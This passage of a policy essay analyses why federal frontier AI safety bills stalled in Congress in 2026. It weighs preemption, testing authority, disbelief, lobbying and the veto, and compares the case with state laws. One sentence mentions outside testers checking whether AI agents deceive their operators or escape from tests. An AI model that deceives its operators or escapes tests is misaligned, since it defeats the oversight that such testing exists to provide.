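By the end of the month, the talks had stopped. Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that the committee could take it up only after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He had already canceled one committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. In this case a present harm took committee time from catastrophic risk, whereas critics of the catastrophe debate fear the opposite.

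### After the talks stopped

On 7 October, Cantwell published six principles of her own, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would set safety standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously. An aide said national security experts might test whether a model could help design a nuclear or biological weapon, while outside testers might check whether agents deceive their operators or escape from tests. Independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. The principles did not specify penalties, which Cantwell's staff expected to be worked out in talks with other senators.

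The White House and some Republicans in Congress preferred voluntary standards. President Trump dismissed the danger in September but sounded less certain by November. *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes him as saying he doesn't mind guardrails, provided they don't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation".

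That same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety plans and incident reports, bring in outside checks, fine violators, and give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could adopt stricter laws. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, also wants to leave room for the states. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text.

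These are the main federal proposals of 2026, with the obstacle that the people involved have named:

| Proposal | How far it got | Who would check developers | Obstacle named |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Private assessors with a federal license | Preemption of state laws |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Talks, no published text | In dispute | Who runs the tests; state laws; too little time |
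| Hawley and Blumenthal | Introduced in the Senate | Energy Department | No vote scheduled |
| Lieu and Moran | Introduced in the House | Homeland Security could order a shutdown | Too little support |
| Cantwell | Six principles | NIST, government testers and outside groups | Enforcement still undecided |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Government and outside reviewers | None yet |

Hardly anyone in this list said a bill had stopped because experts disagreed about the probability of catastrophe. This gives premise 3 little support, though it doesn't prove the disagreement was unimportant, since politicians may not name their real reasons or may not know them.

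### Disbelief

The simplest explanation for the deadlock is that the people in charge don't believe in the danger. In September, Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". House Speaker Mike Johnson said fears that AI would wipe out humanity were overstated and that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". Disbelief explains a good deal about the House, because a Speaker who thinks this has little reason to schedule a vote.

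Disagreement about catastrophic risk explains much less about the Senate, where Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar all accepted that catastrophic risks deserved a law but couldn't write one together. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to take the lead. The Institute for Law & AI and Anthropic both worry about the danger but had doubts about the proposed bills. Even if every member of Congress had been convinced of the risk, they would still have had to decide who runs the tests.

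Johnson also made an argument closer to the argument from disagreement. He told NBC that he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress doesn't yet understand. His objection is more about not knowing the remedy than about not knowing the risk. It hardly applies to a duty to report incidents, which would help Congress find out what works.

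The September warnings are the closest thing to a test of whether agreement produces laws. For a few days, leaders of rival companies seemed to agree that the race was too fast, but Congress still didn't act. The test is weak because company leaders are only part of the expert community, and Gold and Wu think their unity was mostly an appearance. Still, it is some evidence against expecting a law to follow once the experts agree.

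David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, replied to the company leaders that if they think frontier AI is advancing too fast, they can slow down without a law. His reply works better as a test of their sincerity than as a policy, because a company gains little by slowing down alone, whereas a law could bind every company, at least within the United States.

### State laws

Preemption is the obstacle people name most often. Roll Call reports that it made the FRONTIER Act unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* treats it as perhaps the most notable part of the June draft.

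The July bill is narrower than the draft. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. It would not affect state laws on how people use AI, laws that protect children, or laws that apply to everyone. But its official summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. Those are the only binding frontier safety laws in the country, so to back the bill, a legislator who supports them would have to give up existing state laws for a federal law that Congress might later weaken.

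Companies have good reason to want a single rule. If ten states each set a different deadline for reporting the same incident, companies would do more paperwork without making anyone safer. But the three state laws are very similar and so far affect only a few developers. Hochul described the RAISE Act as building on California's law to create a common standard.

The dispute over preemption is partly about jurisdiction, like the one that held up federal law on automated vehicles, but it is also connected to disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will see little loss if a weak federal law replaces three modest state laws. Someone who thinks it likely will want a strong federal law in exchange, which is almost exactly Cantwell's condition. Disagreement about the risk can therefore make a compromise harder to reach even when nobody mentions it.

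Preemption can't explain every stalled bill. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models, hasn't had a vote either, and preemption isn't the reported obstacle. In September the two senators were still pressing their leaders to hold a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The SAFE AI Act will be a useful test because it leaves state laws in place. If it attracts the Democrats and safety groups who disliked the FRONTIER Act but loses the Republicans who wanted one national rule, then preemption was central. If it stalls for some other reason, the dispute over state laws was probably obscuring another obstacle.

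### Who runs the tests

The dispute about testing best explains the Senate's failure, because the negotiators themselves were arguing about it. The proposals would assign testing to at least three different federal departments, and some would rely heavily on private organizations.

King argues for licensed private assessors on grounds of flexibility. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government has to do the checking first because no independent market of private assessors exists yet, and that it could hand over some of the work if one develops. This seems right for the next few years, because a new assessor would need staff who understand frontier models, and most such people work for the companies it would assess. But the government has the same trouble hiring them, so its advantage may be small.

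Trahan wants the Commerce Department in charge because the public could see what it does, which isn't true of the national security agencies. But a detailed public account of how close a model comes to designing a weapon could itself be dangerous, which is presumably why Cantwell's aide would leave those tests to national security experts.

Legislators can reach an incompletely theorized agreement on audits and leave the dispute about testing to a standards committee, but in the Senate the dispute arose early enough to stop the bill. California avoided it by letting each developer write its own plan. That made SB 53 easy to pass, but Anthropic and the safety groups feared that the Senate talks would lead to the same arrangement. A dispute about testing therefore blocks a law only if enough legislators insist on strong testing, and those who do tend to consider the risk serious.

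### China, lobbying and the veto

Johnson also opposed a moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose its lead over China. This is a strong argument against a long halt that China doesn't join, but a much weaker one against a duty to report a break-in within 72 hours, which would hardly slow anyone down. It is also unclear whether the argument favors regulation or opposes it, since Obernolte promoted the FRONTIER Act as a way to keep the United States the global leader in AI. Competition with China probably explains why Congress isn't seriously considering a pause, but it explains very little about why lighter bills failed.

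Lobbying is harder to assess because so much of it is private. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Since then, investors and executives have put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. News of this spending may well deter legislators from regulating AI.

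But the companies no longer want the same thing, so industry opposition alone doesn't explain why bills were blocked in 2026. Investors allied with Trump even complain that the largest developers are exaggerating the danger to get rules that suit them. Lobbying seems to explain what bills contain better than whether any bill passes. A company's support for regulation may also be insincere. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) observes that AI companies can propose sweeping policies they know are unlikely to be adopted, and can later claim to have warned everyone.

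Basu expects Trump to veto any meaningful regulation, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Leaders with little time won't spend it on a bill they expect to lose, which explains some of the reluctance in September. But no bill got far enough for Trump to veto, and his statements have changed from month to month. The veto also can't explain why Congress passed no frontier safety law in 2023 and 2024, when President Biden wanted AI legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI was openly asking for licenses for powerful models in 2023.

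Congress's ordinary slowness deserves more weight than it usually gets in this debate, and may explain part of the deadlock over AI legislation. Only a few percent of the bills introduced in Congress become law, and most need 60 of 100 votes to get through the Senate. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, cited the tight schedule and other priorities when he said he didn't see an AI bill getting a vote. A bill introduced in July of an election year normally hasn't become law by December.

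### Comparing the cases

The comparison with the states helps to separate the explanations:

| | California 2024 | California 2025 | New York 2025 | Congress 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agreed about the risk | No | No | No | No |
| Government could stop a release | Yes | No | Removed to get a signature | In several proposals |
| Would displace other laws | No | No | No | In the leading proposals |
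| Governor or president | Objected to the bill | Supported it | Supported it after changes | Opposed most regulation |
| Result | Veto | Law | Law | No law |

Experts disagreed in all four cases, but two of those cases still ended in a law, so disagreement alone can't explain why the other two didn't. The cost of the rule and the attitude of the governor or president fit the results better. Only Congress faces the added complication of preemption.

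Disagreement may still have limited what could pass. The existing laws are inexpensive ones that both camps in the forecasting project could accept, and the provisions that needed an estimate of the risk were dropped or remain stalled. This comparison is consistent with a weaker version of premise 3: without agreement about the risk, legislatures can pass inexpensive rules but have great difficulty passing expensive ones.

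Four cases are weak evidence even for that. There are more possible causes than cases, and several of them changed together. Between 2024 and 2025, SB 1047's release ban was dropped, the academics' report appeared, developers published new evidence about biological risks, and Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI. Any of these could have helped SB 53. Experts didn't agree in any of the cases, so we can't tell what Congress would have done if they had. Its record on automated vehicles suggests that it might have done nothing.

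The United States is an unusual place to test how disagreement about catastrophic risk affects regulation. Most of the leading developers are there, so its legislators hear more from the companies and have more to lose from a bad rule. Its states can act when Congress doesn't, which relieves some of the pressure on Congress but creates a fight over whether federal law should preempt state law. The EU has no presidential veto and fewer frontier developers, and it adopted duties for frontier models in 2024. A country with no frontier developers would have little to lose by passing a strict law but would struggle to enforce it against companies abroad.

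A law's passage is also weak evidence that it works. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and it didn't prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. It may have given California officials an earlier or fuller account of the incident, which is all most of its provisions were designed to do.

Finally, a list of vetoes and stalled bills omits the provisions that legislators decided not to propose. Wiener left the release ban out of SB 53 because Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill that contained it, and other legislators have surely dropped strict provisions before anyone saw them. If disagreement among experts has most of its effect at that stage, the list will understate its importance.
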